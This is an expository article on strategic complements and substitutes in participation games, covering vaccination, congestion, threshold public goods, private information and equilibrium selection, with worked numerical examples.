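# Strategic complements and strategic substitutes in participation games, and where the two labels mislead

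## What the two labels mean

A participation game is a model from game theory in which each player either takes part or stays out, and how much a player gains from taking part depends on how many others do. Protests, elections and vaccination campaigns can be described this way. *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games* (Frankel 2024) begins with other examples, including the choice of whether to buy an electric car, sign up to an online platform or keep one's savings in a bank.

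Economists call players' actions in a participation game strategic complements if other people's participation strengthens a player's own reason to take part, and strategic substitutes if it weakens that reason. The terms date from the 1980s and are now standard, but the everyday meanings of "complement" and "substitute" fit the technical ones badly. In many games, the right label also differs between players or between low and high turnout.

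### The gain from participating

Frankel's notation makes the definitions exact. Let ℓ be the share of the other players who take part, somewhere between 0 and 1. Write u(1, ℓ) for a player's payoff from taking part and u(0, ℓ) for the payoff from staying out. The gain from participating is the difference:

π(ℓ) = u(1, ℓ) − u(0, ℓ)

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, a player's best response is to take part when π(ℓ) is positive and stay out when it is negative; when it is zero, either action is a best response. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others' actions, so nobody can do better by switching alone.

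Actions are strategic complements if π(ℓ) never falls as ℓ rises, and strategic substitutes if π(ℓ) never rises. The labels depend on the slope of π and not its height, so a label alone does not show whether anyone will take part. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew yes-or-no choices as two payoff curves, one for each option, with the gain as the vertical gap between them. In two of the paper's examples, shipowners do better by staying out whatever the others do, so none join if left to themselves. In the first, owners of whaling boats can join a scheme that limits the catch, and the more of them join, the more whales an outsider takes. In the second, owners can share the cost of a lighthouse, and each share shrinks as more of them pay. The bribe or penalty needed to bring in one more owner therefore grows with membership in the whaling scheme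 (substitutes) and shrinks with membership in the lighthouse scheme (complements).

### Where the terms come from

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined the terms for competing firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985. They studied how a firm's action in one market changes its rivals' behaviour in another. The effect depends on whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profitability. A rival's marginal profitability is the extra profit it would earn by being slightly more aggressive itself.

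If two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs, the second firm's profit is q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). Its marginal profit is 12 − q₁ − 2q₂, which falls by one for each unit the first firm adds, so the outputs are strategic substitutes. In a participation game, a player chooses whether to participate instead of how much to produce, and π replaces marginal profit.

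Bulow and colleagues showed that the type of market does not determine which label applies. Price competition produces strategic complements when demand is linear, but quantity competition also produces them when demand has constant elasticity (when a one per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage). Whether the goods are complementary does not determine the label either. Ohnishi (2011) classes coffee and sugar as complementary goods that go with strategic complements, but also gives an example from computing in which the goods are complementary and the actions are strategic substitutes. Schelling, writing before the terms existed, used "complementarity" in a different sense, for situations in which everyone is better off if the population divides between the two options.

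### Helping is different from encouraging

The labels describe how one player's action affects another's incentive to take part. Its effect on the other's payoff is an externality, and the most common mistake is to confuse the two by reading "complements" as "mutually beneficial". In the notation above, externalities are the slopes of u(1, ℓ) and u(0, ℓ), while the label depends on the slope of the difference u(1, ℓ) − u(0, ℓ). Both curves can rise with ℓ whether that difference grows or shrinks. Schelling drew a diagram of each case, and in both everyone gains when others take part. If the curve for taking part is the flatter of the two, they cross at a stable point where some take part and some do not. If it is the steeper, the stable outcomes are that everyone takes part or no one does.

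The textbook chapter *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes* (Heifetz, 2012) classifies games by whether a player wants the others to do more and whether the player wants to do more if they do. Combining these two attributes gives four kinds of game.

| | Others' action encourages a player (complements) | Others' action discourages a player (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Others' action helps a player | Adopting a shared technology | Vaccination |
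| Others' action harms a player | An arms race | A crowded road |

The word "complements" suggests a case like a shared technology, where each new user makes the product more useful to existing users and more attractive to everyone else. Vaccination also benefits others, but it is a strategic substitute because each person's gain from it falls as more people are vaccinated. Suppose the discomfort and risk of the vaccine amount to a loss of 2, while going without it means an expected loss from illness of 10 if nobody else is vaccinated and 1 if nearly everybody is. Other people's vaccinations only help the unvaccinated person, yet they reduce the gain from vaccination from 8 to −1. Schelling illustrated the difficulty by asking parents what they would choose for their own children if the health service announced that the best policy was to vaccinate two-thirds of the population, and that once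 two-thirds had been vaccinated it was better to go without.

In an arms race, when one country arms, it harms the others and encourages them to arm too. Suppose a country's payoff is 0 if nobody arms, −1 if it arms alone, −10 if it alone stays unarmed and −4 if everyone arms. Its gain from arming is then −1 if its neighbours are unarmed and 6 if they are armed, so the countries' decisions to arm are strategic complements. On a crowded road, each extra car slows the rest and gives the next driver a reason to go another way. Schelling observed, however, that when drivers can choose between two highways, one who picks the second adds to the congestion there and relieves it on the first, so the same choice harms some people and helps others.

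The sign of an externality also depends on which option one treats as the action. In the vaccination game, the externality is positive if the action is getting vaccinated and negative if the action is skipping the vaccine. The slope of the incentive is the same either way, because the gain from skipping is −π, the share who skip is 1 − ℓ, and the two reversals cancel. But this holds only if every player's options are relabelled together. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that reversing the order of one player's actions turns a two-player game of substitutes into a game of complements. This does not work with three players, because the other two players' actions are still substitutes for each other.

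Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, tested all four kinds of game in a laboratory. Their 110 students played in fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds, each choosing a number from 0 to 28 instead of yes or no. The equilibrium choice, the equilibrium payoff, the best joint payoff and the reward for cheating a cooperative partner were the same in every version. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, pairs averaged 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. This is probably because a self-interested partner's best reply to a more cooperative choice is to cooperate somewhat more under complements and less under substitutes. Whether the externality was positive or negative made no significant difference. The gap between complements and substitutes may depend on a known last round, since Mermer, Müller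 and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, found no difference in average choices when the game had no fixed end.

### Two small games

Five neighbours are deciding whether to join a messaging service. Joining costs 3 and brings a benefit of 2 for each other neighbour who joins; staying out brings 0. Elsewhere, five drivers are choosing between a main road, which always takes the same time, and a shortcut that saves 5 minutes when empty and 2 minutes less for every other driver on it. The gains from participating run in opposite directions:

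| Number of others taking part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining the service | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gain from taking the shortcut | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

A neighbour wants to join if at least two others do, so nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria, and no number in between is stable. If two enthusiasts join regardless, the other three follow. People expect this bandwagon effect from complements, and Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used it to model how a whole economy might get stuck at low activity. They wrote that several equilibria *may* arise, since complementarity does not guarantee them. If the cost of joining rises from 3 to 9, the gain from joining runs from −9 when nobody else joins to −1 when everybody else does. The gain still rises at the same rate as others join, but the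 only equilibrium is for nobody to join.

A driver, by contrast, wants the shortcut if at most two others take it, so exactly three drivers end up there. If two of them would take it whatever the others do, only one more joins them and the total is still three, because each driver on the shortcut makes it less attractive to the rest. Rapoport, Seale and Sundali (1995), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, studied the same structure in the laboratory, using a payoff from entering a market that rises with the difference between its capacity and the number of entrants. In a related experiment with 20 players, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, found that individuals followed very different rules but the group coordinated quickly.

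Multiple equilibria can arise under substitutes as well as complements, though people often treat them as the mark of complements. The shortcut game has ten equilibria without any randomising, one for each set of three drivers. *Participation Games* (Anderson and Engers, 2005) shows more generally that there can be many equilibria when payoffs fall with the number of participants, but only three when payoffs rise. For the messaging service, the third has each neighbour joining with probability 3/8, which leaves everyone indifferent. Complements are distinctive because their equilibria can differ in how many people take part, whereas the ten in the shortcut game differ only in who does.

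Neither label guarantees a good result. In equilibrium, three drivers take the shortcut and save 1 minute each, but two would save 3 minutes each, so the shortcut is overcrowded. By contrast, too few people may join the messaging service. Its equilibrium with the most members is best for everyone, but Vives and Vravosinos derive that ranking from a separate assumption, that each player gains when others do more. That assumption fails in an arms race, where the best equilibrium is the one with the fewest weapons.

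### Private information, free-riding and being pivotal

The neighbours and drivers know one another's payoffs, but protesters and depositors usually do not. A private signal is information that only one player observes, such as a rumour about a bank's health or how hard it would be for that player to turn up. When players have private signals, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each signal the player might receive. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player's rule is best given that player's information and the rules the others follow.

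The rule is often a cutoff strategy, in which a player participates exactly when the signal or cost is on one side of a fixed value. Suppose each driver privately knows how many minutes the empty shortcut would save, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, and all of them take it when the saving exceeds a cutoff v. A driver then expects 4(1 − v/10) others on the shortcut, each adding 2 minutes. The driver exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so v = 8(1 − v/10), and v is about 4.4 minutes. Private signals can also reduce the number of equilibria. When players receive slightly different readings of the same unknown payoff, Frankel proves under broad conditions that only one cutoff equilibrium exists, even where full participation and no participation would both be equilibria under full information.

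Free-riding means staying out because others will secure the shared benefit anyway. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, describes farmers in south-east Asia who depend on shared irrigation works, where a farmer who contributes nothing still benefits from what the others contribute. Free-riding suggests substitutes, but it can also occur without them, as in the lighthouse example, where some owners free-ride even though the temptation to stay out shrinks as more owners pay.

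A player is pivotal when their participation decides whether the joint effort succeeds. If a project needs three of five people, each is pivotal only when exactly two of the others turn up. Someone who finds turning up a burden and cares only about success will decide based on how likely it is that exactly two others will come. A larger expected turnout can raise or lower that chance.

### Three questions

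A claim that a game "has strategic complements" is incomplete unless the reader knows whose incentive it refers to, what range of participation it covers, and what is held fixed.

Players in the same game can respond differently to what others do. When others take up a fashion, a trendsetter drops it and an imitator adopts it, so no single label fits the game they play together. Firms can also differ in how strongly they respond. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues, in which large firms showed strong strategic complementarity in their pricing and small firms showed none.

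The slope can also change sign. A party can be too empty or too full, so the gain from going might be −2, 1, 3, 1 and −1 as the number of other guests rises from zero to four. The actions are complements up to two other guests and substitutes after that. Some changes of sign matter little, because several of Frankel's results require only that the gain, once positive, never turns negative at a higher turnout. A gain that falls from 3 to 1 and then recovers meets this condition, but the party example does not, because the gain falls to −1 with four other guests.

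The last question is the easiest to overlook. A busy restaurant means a longer wait, which puts a diner off, but it also suggests that the food is good. The gain π(ℓ) is defined by varying the number of other diners while holding the quality of the food fixed. Defined this way, the gain from dining there falls as the crowd grows, so the diners' choices are strategic substitutes. If diners instead judge the food by the size of the crowd, a fuller restaurant may well be more attractive. An observer who sees people choose the busier of two restaurants cannot tell from that alone whether they enjoy company or are inferring that the food is better.

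## How the properties are defined and checked under private information

When players have private information, the gain π(ℓ) has two versions. The first is the gain in a given state of the world, where a state specifies everything the players are unsure about, such as the health of a bank or one another's costs. The second is the gain a player expects after averaging over the states consistent with the player's own signal, and over what the others will do in each of them. A modeller usually writes down the first, but players act on the second. Checking a label state by state is therefore useful only if the label also holds for the expected gain. Whether it does depends on which of two conditions the modeller has checked.

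### Increasing differences and single crossing

A player's payoff has increasing differences if the gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one never falls when other players raise their actions. In a participation game, the higher action is normally taking part, and increasing differences is then equivalent to strategic complements. Decreasing differences, where the gain never rises, corresponds to strategic substitutes.

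The single-crossing condition concerns only the sign of the gain, like the requirement behind several of Frankel's results. As more others take part, a gain of zero or more must not turn negative, and a positive gain must stay positive. Under the reverse condition, the gain can cross zero only from above. Monaco and Sabarwal call this the "dual single-crossing property" in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes* (2012). If a player knows the state, only single crossing matters, because it ensures that more participation by others never turns a participant into a non-participant.

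Economists often prefer the weaker condition because it does not depend on the scale of the payoffs. Suppose that joining a venture pays £4 and staying out pays £0 when few others join, while joining pays £121 and staying out pays £100 when many others join. In money, the gain from joining rises from 4 to 21. If the player's utility is the square root of money, the gain falls from 2 to 1, so differences are now decreasing. But the gain is positive in both cases on either scale, and it would be under any increasing utility function. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give this as a reason why increasing differences is often too strong an assumption when attitudes to risk matter.

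### What averaging preserves

Increasing differences in each state carry over to the expected gain from participating, given a player's signal. One strategy is higher than another if it prescribes participation at every signal where the other does. When the other players switch to higher strategies, participation does not fall in any state, so neither does the gain. The player's own signal has not changed, so the weights on the states stay the same, and the weighted average of the gains does not fall. Vives and Vravosinos write that the game with private information inherits complementarity from the games in the separate states. The same reasoning applies to decreasing differences.

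Single crossing is not preserved when payoffs are averaged over states. Suppose a stallholder is deciding whether to attend a fair. In state A the fair draws a crowd, and a stall earns more if it has few rivals. In state B every stall loses money, but a little less if more stalls share the costs.

| Gain from attending | Few others attend | Many others attend |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 4 | 1 |
| State B | −3 | −2 |
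| Average at even odds | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each state satisfies single crossing, since the gain never changes sign within a row. A stallholder who knew the state would attend in A and stay away in B, however many others came. But a stallholder who thinks the two states equally likely attends if few others do and stays away if many do. This violates single crossing, which rules out switching from attending to staying away as more others attend. If all the stallholders are equally unsure, they are in much the same position as the drivers choosing the shortcut.

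The reversal happens whenever the probability p of state A is between 3/7 and 2/3, not only at even odds. The expected gain from attending is 7p − 3 when few others attend and 3p − 2 when many do. Within that range, the stallholder attends in the first case and stays away in the second. Below 3/7 the stallholder stays away in both cases, and above 2/3 the stallholder attends in both.

Quah and Strulovici found the exact condition that prevents it, which they call signed-ratio monotonicity. Take two states in which the gain has opposite signs, and divide the size of the loss in the bad state by the size of the gain in the good one. This ratio gives the odds on the good state at which the player breaks even, and it must never rise as more others take part. For the stallholder it rises from 3/4 to 2, so the condition fails. (Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, and odds of 2 to 1 are a probability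 of 2/3, which are the two limits just found.)

Let f be the gain from taking part in the good state, g the negative gain in the bad state, and α the odds on the good state. The expected gain has the same sign as αf + g, so the player takes part when α is greater than −g/f. If −g/f rises with participation, some odds lie between its old and new values, and a player with those odds takes part when few others do and stays out when many do. If −g/f never rises, no such odds exist.

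The condition is weaker than requiring increasing differences in every state. If the gain in state A fell only from 4 to 3, the break-even odds would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. The expected gain would then satisfy single crossing whatever the stallholder believed, even though the stalls still compete in state A.

With more than two states, single crossing holds for every possible belief if and only if each pair of states meets the condition. This is demanding when a state includes every other player's private information. Quah and Strulovici therefore prove a second version that compares only pairs of states in which everyone's information is at least as high in one as in the other, but it adds a condition on how the gain varies with each player's information. Their applications show that people can check such conditions in practice. In one, a firm is unsure of demand and becomes less averse to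 risk as its profits grow. Under a mild assumption about how demand varies, a cut in its marginal cost leads it to produce more, as it would if it knew demand.

Choi and Smith (2017) extended the approach to curves that rise and then fall, like the gain from going to the party. Averaging can also destroy this shape. If the party is best with two other guests under one guest list and with twenty under another, the expected gain may have two peaks. Choi and Smith give a condition under which it has only one.

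### Complements when players hold private information

So far the player's own signal has stayed fixed. A theory of participation also has to say who takes part, and for that it matters how the gain changes with the signal. Economists use the word "type" for whatever a player privately knows, such as a signal or a personal cost. Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, found conditions under which higher types do more. For a choice between taking part and staying out, there are three:

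1. A player's gain from taking part never falls when others take part.
2. The gain never falls when any player's type rises, including the player's own.
3. The higher a player's type, the higher the player expects the others' types to be.

In the third condition, "higher" is meant in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, so when the player's type rises, probability can shift only towards higher types of the other players. This holds, for example, if types are affiliated, which roughly means that a high value of one type makes high values of the others more likely throughout their range.

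The third condition is easy to overlook because it concerns beliefs rather than payoffs. Suppose Ann joins a choir exactly when she is in a good mood. Joining costs Bob 1 in a good mood and 2 in a bad mood, and Ann's company is worth 3 to him. If their moods always differ, Bob stays at home when he is in a good mood, because he expects Ann to be absent. In a bad mood he expects her to be there, so he joins for a gain of 1. The first two conditions hold, but Bob joins only when joining costs him more.

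When all three conditions hold, the game has a highest and a lowest Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and in both of them each player's action rises with type. In a participation game, this means players use cutoff strategies. Other equilibria may exist in which players do not use cutoffs, but they lie between these two. The highest and lowest equilibria both move up if players come to expect one another's types to be higher. Van Zandt and Vives do not assume a common prior, so their result also covers players who disagree about how likely the states are.

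*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives 2007) applies the result to a large population deciding whether to adopt a technology. In a simple version, the benefit of adopting equals the share of people who adopt, and each person privately knows their own cost. A low cost counts as a high type. Costs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and we first assume they are independent across people.

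We find the highest equilibrium by starting from full participation and working down. A person who expects everyone to adopt will adopt at any cost below 1. Only about 99.4 per cent of people have costs below 1, so the benefit is about 0.994 and the cutoff falls to that figure. After another step or two, it settles at about 0.993. If we start from no participation instead, the cutoff rises from 0 to about 0.007, which gives the lowest equilibrium. A third equilibrium lies between these two, with a cutoff of 0.5.

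If costs have a correlation of 0.8, the only remaining equilibrium has a cutoff of 0.5. Someone with a cost of 0.993 would infer that other people's costs are probably high too. If everyone used the old cutoff, this person would expect only about 79 per cent to adopt, which is not enough to cover the cost.

In this version, if the average cost falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the cutoff rises to about 0.596. Someone with a cost of 0.55 now adopts, even though their own cost hasn't changed, because they expect more of the others to adopt. Each extra adopter gives others more reason to join, so the cutoff rises by almost twice as much as the average cost falls.

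The two extreme equilibria are useful even to someone who doubts that people play equilibria. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves that in games of complements, every strategy that players could justify by reasoning about one another's rationality lies between these two equilibria. It also shows that under a broad class of learning processes, players' choices eventually fall within the same bounds.

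### Why substitutes are harder

Under substitutes, the expected gain from taking part still falls when others adopt higher strategies, so the label still applies. But if players with higher types also expect others to have higher types, a player's best response may no longer be a cutoff strategy. An encouraging signal gives a player more reason to take part, but it also leads her to expect that others have encouraging signals and will take part, which reduces her expected gain.

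Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, compared the two cases in one model. A player's gain from taking part is x − cL, where x is their private value and L is the share of players who stay out. Actions are complements if c is positive, because absentees then reduce the gain, and substitutes if c is negative, because absentees then increase it. Each x varies around an unknown average with variance 1. Suppose the players' prior uncertainty about that average also has variance 1.

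For c between about −6.1 and 6.1, the model has exactly one cutoff equilibrium. Above 6.1 it can have three. Below −6.1 it may have none, because a player just above a candidate cutoff values participation slightly more than a player at the cutoff, but expects so many more people to turn up that staying out is better.

Players can try to work out what to do by ruling out bad strategies, then the strategies that become bad once those are gone, and so on. Under complements, this process leads to a single answer for all c up to 6.1, but under substitutes it already fails to do so when c is below about −2.0. Both labels can therefore still be applied under private information, although the further predictions that come with complements do not carry over to substitutes. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) later recovered some of these predictions by extending the method of selecting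 an equilibrium through slightly noisy signals to substitutes and to any mixture of the two.

### Which action counts as higher

All these definitions assume that one action has been labelled the higher one. Usually this is taking part, but the payoffs don't require it. For example, two flatmates each decide whether to take out the rubbish. Each gains 3 if it is gone, and anyone who takes it out loses 2. A flatmate's net gain from taking it out is 1 if the other leaves it and −2 if the other takes it out, so their actions are strategic substitutes.

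Reversing the order of actions for the second flatmate only, so that leaving the rubbish is the higher action, turns the game into one of complements without changing any payoffs. When the second flatmate moves up, from doing the job to leaving it, the first flatmate's gain from doing it rises from −2 to 1. When the first flatmate moves up, from leaving the job to doing it, the second's gain from leaving it rises from −1 to 2. Vives and Vravosinos point out this reversal.

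The results about complements then apply, but "highest" no longer means that more people take part. The first flatmate takes out the rubbish in the highest equilibrium and the second does in the lowest, with the same number of bags going out in both.

Reversing the order of actions fails once there is a third flatmate, whose actions must be ordered the same way as those of one of the other two. When every player's action matters to every other player, reversal works only if the players can be split into two groups, with complements within each group and substitutes between them.

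Barthel and Hoffmann (2020), in *Characterizing Monotone Games*, studied when relabelling actions can turn games from a broad class with mixed interactions into games from a better-behaved class that includes games of complements. They proved that, under mild conditions on how the actions are ordered, the only relabelling that can do this is reversing orders.

Echenique (2004), in *A characterization of strategic complementarities*, allowed much more freedom and reached a very different answer. Echenique ranks whole strategy profiles, which list what every player does, rather than each player's actions, and looks for a ranking under which the players' joint best response moves up when the profile does. Such a ranking always exists if the game has two or more equilibria without randomising. If the game has exactly one, the ranking exists, with some technical qualifications, when repeated best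 responses never cycle.

The proof for several equilibria is simple. We rank one equilibrium lowest and another highest, and leave all other profiles unranked against each other. Each of these two equilibria is the best response to itself, so moving up the ranking either raises the joint best response or leaves it unchanged. By this standard even the shortcut game has complementarities, because it has ten equilibria. For example, we could rank the outcome in which drivers 1, 2 and 3 take the shortcut lowest, and the one in which drivers 3, 4 and 5 take it highest.

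Such a ranking predicts nothing, since every possible outcome lies between the top and the bottom. Echenique concludes in the 2001 working-paper version that complementarity alone has very little predictive power, but becomes useful when combined with other facts about a game, such as how equilibria respond to change. The working paper contains examples in which no ranking can both preserve complementarity and reproduce a given shift in equilibrium. For a participation game, the natural extra fact is that "higher" means taking part for every player. A claim about complements is then a claim about turnout that can be false.

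In some games, no ranking of the actions gives strategic complements for both players or strategic substitutes for both. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Best responses cycle, so there is no equilibrium without randomising. The trendsetter and the imitator are playing this game if each cares only about whether the other has adopted the fashion.

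### Games that mix the two

The trendsetter and the imitator need separate labels. Monaco and Sabarwal define the properties separately for each player, by whether that player's best response rises or falls when others raise their actions. In one of their examples, more crime leads the police to enforce the law more, but more enforcement leads the criminal to commit less crime.

Mixed games can lack the ordered equilibria found in games of complements. Suppose two imitators each join a club if and only if the other imitator does, and a contrarian joins only if neither of them does. In one equilibrium the imitators join and the contrarian stays out, and in the other the contrarian is the only member. Neither equilibrium is higher than the other, because moving between them requires some players to join and others to leave. Monaco and Sabarwal report, from their own earlier work, that no two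 equilibria can be ranked if one player's best response strictly rises with the others' actions and another's strictly falls. A game with several equilibria then has no highest or lowest one, so the usual method of predicting how complements respond to change is not available.

A weaker prediction holds when a change makes higher actions more attractive to everyone, and at least one player has strict substitutes and always has a single best response. Monaco and Sabarwal prove that no new equilibrium can then lie below an old one, though individual players may still do less. In their example, an established firm loses staff and know-how to an entrant. In one equilibrium, the established firm produces 2 and the entrant produces 4. After demand increases, there is an equilibrium in which they produce about 1.7 and 8.6. The established firm produces less because the entrant's expansion outweighs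 the direct effect of higher demand. To guarantee that everyone does more, one has to check that the direct effect outweighs the effect of other players' expansion, but only for players with substitutes.

### Checking one player at a time

The first step is to order the actions, which in a participation game means treating taking part as the higher action for everyone. The next is to pick a player and one other person, hold the state and everyone else's choices fixed, and compare the player's gain from taking part when the other person joins with the gain when that person stays out. With three players there are six ordered pairs to check in each state, because two players may affect each other differently. A player can have a single label for the whole game only if all of that player's comparisons go in the same direction. If the direction changes as turnout grows, the label holds only over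 a range of turnout, as it did at the party.

If a player's gain from participating rises with others' participation in every state, it also rises on average across states, so the label does not depend on the player's beliefs. If the gain only keeps its sign as participation rises, the modeller also has to compare the break-even odds across states. In the fair example, checking only the sign in each state would have missed the reversal.

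Predicting who takes part also requires checking how a player's expectations about the others change with the player's own signal. This check varies the signal while holding the others' strategies fixed, whereas the label depends on what happens when their strategies change and the signal stays fixed. If a good signal also changes what the player thinks participation is worth, confusing the two comparisons can make substitutes look like complements, as with the diners.

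When people act in more than one round, checking conditions on payoffs may be the wrong test. *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games* (Feng and Sabarwal, 2020) studies games in which two players make a yes-or-no choice, see the result and then choose again. The standard conditions, which include single crossing, hold in almost none of these games because they require each player to be indifferent in two of the four possible second rounds. Best responses that rise with the other player's strategy are far more common, so in such games it is better to check the responses directly if the payoffs are known. An observer who sees only people's choices has to infer the direction of their responses with statistical tests.

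## A joint project that needs enough contributors

*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) opens with an example in which two colleagues, Abe and Bob, each decide whether to work on a shared project. The project succeeds if both work, succeeds with probability q if only one does, and fails if neither does. Success is worth 1 to each of them, whether or not he worked, and working costs c. Depending on q, Bob's effort can make Abe's worthwhile or unnecessary.

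Let r be the chance, in Abe's view, that Bob works. If Bob works, Abe's effort raises the probability of success from q to 1. If Bob doesn't, Abe's effort raises it from 0 to q. Abe's gain from working is therefore

π(r) = (1 − q)r + q(1 − r) − c

Its slope in r is 1 − 2q, so the colleagues' actions are strategic complements when q is below 1/2 and strategic substitutes when q is above 1/2. If q is 0.2, one person can do little alone, so Abe wants Bob to work with him. If q is 0.8, one person will probably succeed alone, and Abe would prefer that Bob do the work. Each colleague is tempted to free-ride in both cases.

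Basak et al. also give the colleagues private information. Half of all projects are good, and the rest are worthless even if completed. Suppose that each colleague recognises a good project 40 per cent of the time, never mistakes a worthless project for a good one, and has a cost of 0.5. A colleague who sees no sign of quality still thinks the project is good with probability 0.375, but that is too low to justify the cost even if one person's effort were sure to decide the outcome. The only remaining question is whether a colleague who recognises a good project will work if the other would also work after recognising one.

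If they judge independently, r is 0.4 and the gain is 0.2q − 0.1, so a colleague works if q is at least 0.5. If they start reading the same reports, each still recognises a good project 40 per cent of the time, but when one does, the other has a 70 per cent chance of having recognised it too, so r is 0.7. The gain becomes 0.2 − 0.4q, and a colleague works if q is at most 0.5.

| Gain from working on a project recognised as good | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
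|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements (r = 0.4) | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| More similar judgements (r = 0.7) | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

The shared reports change only what each colleague expects the other to do, since neither learns anything new about quality from them. Their effect therefore has the same sign as the slope 1 − 2q.

The table assumes that both colleagues follow the same rule without randomising. In the supplement to the version published in 2026, Basak and colleagues drop this assumption and find the same pattern when c is above 1/2. With their cost of 0.6, their recognition rate of one in three and a q of 0.7, there is an equilibrium under independent judgements in which each colleague works on three-quarters of the projects he recognises as good. If their judgements always agree, the equilibrium with the most effort has one colleague working on every project he recognises as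 good and the other on none. Their combined effort on good projects is then a third lower than in the equilibrium with independent judgements.

### The chance of being pivotal

In larger groups, the usual model is the threshold public good, which Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Each member of a group either contributes at a fixed cost or does not, and everyone enjoys the good if contributions reach the threshold. Suppose the group has eleven members, the threshold is four, success is worth 5 to each member and contributing costs 1. One person's gain from joining depends on how many of the other ten join:

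| Number of others who join | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | −1 | 4 | −1 |

If fewer than three others contribute, the project fails whether or not a given player contributes, and if more than three do, it succeeds either way. The player's gain from contributing therefore rises when the number of other contributors goes from two to three and falls when it goes from three to four, so neither "strategic complements" nor "strategic substitutes" describes every case.

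People rarely know exactly how many others will join. If each of the ten others joins independently with probability p, the chance that exactly three do is 120p³(1 − p)⁷. This is about 0.06 if p is 0.1, 0.27 if p is 0.3 and 0.04 if p is 0.6. If p is 0.1, the project will probably fall short whatever one person does, and if p is 0.6, it will probably succeed without that person.

The peak is at p = 0.3, where the expected number of other participants equals the number needed. A small rise in p increases p³ at a proportional rate of 3/p and reduces (1 − p)⁷ at a proportional rate of 7/(1 − p), and these rates are equal at p = 0.3. Actions are therefore complements when people expect fewer than three others to participate on average, and substitutes when they expect more.

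A member is willing to randomise only if the chance of being pivotal equals the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 0.2 here. This happens when every member joins with probability p ≈ 0.20 or p ≈ 0.42. The project succeeds about 16 per cent of the time in the first equilibrium and about 74 per cent in the second. The game also has 330 equilibria in which exactly four people join, and one in which nobody does.

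*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a quick way to count the equilibria in which players randomise. The method lists the gains from contributing when zero others contribute, when one other does and so on, and counts the sign changes. As p runs from 0 to 1, the expected gain crosses zero that many times, or fewer by an even number. The list here runs from −1 to 4 and back to −1, so the expected gain crosses zero twice or not at all. If the cost were more than 27 per cent of the benefit, the expected gain would be negative even at its peak, so there would be no crossings.

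Peña and colleagues also work out which crossings are stable if people gradually switch to whichever option has had the higher payoff. The crossing at 0.20 is unstable because the gain is rising there, so a little extra participation makes joining attractive and more people join. The crossing at 0.42 is stable because the gain is falling there, so extra participation makes joining unattractive and some people stop. Participation decisions are therefore complements at the first equilibrium and substitutes at the second, even though the eleven people and their payoffs are the same.

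Palfrey and Rosenthal compared this arrangement with one that returns contributions if the project fails. With a refund, someone who joins with fewer than three others gains 0 instead of losing 1. The equilibrium at 0.20 disappears, and anyone who expects a small chance of others joining wants to join. But someone who contributes to a project that would have succeeded anyway still loses 1, and the upper equilibrium moves only from about 0.42 to 0.44.

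Uncertainty about the threshold flattens the hump. Suppose the number of others needed is equally likely to be any number from one to five. The chance of being pivotal is then about 0.13, 0.18 and 0.07 at the same three values of p. It never reaches 0.2, so in our example nobody randomises between joining and staying out. If contributing cost only 0.25, the uncertainty would instead raise participation in the upper equilibrium from about 59 to 65 per cent. The experimental study *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* likewise predicts that greater uncertainty will reduce participation to zero when people do not value the project enough.

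### One volunteer, or everyone

The hump disappears at the two extreme thresholds. Diekmann (1985) studied the lower one, where a single contributor is enough, in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A witness to an accident is pivotal only if nobody else calls for help. The chance of that always falls as others become more willing to call, so actions are strategic substitutes throughout.

The benefit is still 5 and the cost 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each witness faces a probability of 0.2 that nobody else calls. Adding witnesses makes help less likely to arrive. With two witnesses, each calls with probability 0.8, and the chance that neither calls is 4 per cent. With eleven, each calls with probability of only about 0.15, and the chance that nobody calls rises to 17 per cent.

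If the project needs all eleven people, one person's decision is pivotal only when the other ten all join. If each of them joins independently with probability p, this happens with probability p¹⁰, which rises with p, so actions are now complements throughout. A person joins if they think p is above about 0.85 and stays out if they think it is lower. Everybody joining and nobody joining are both stable.

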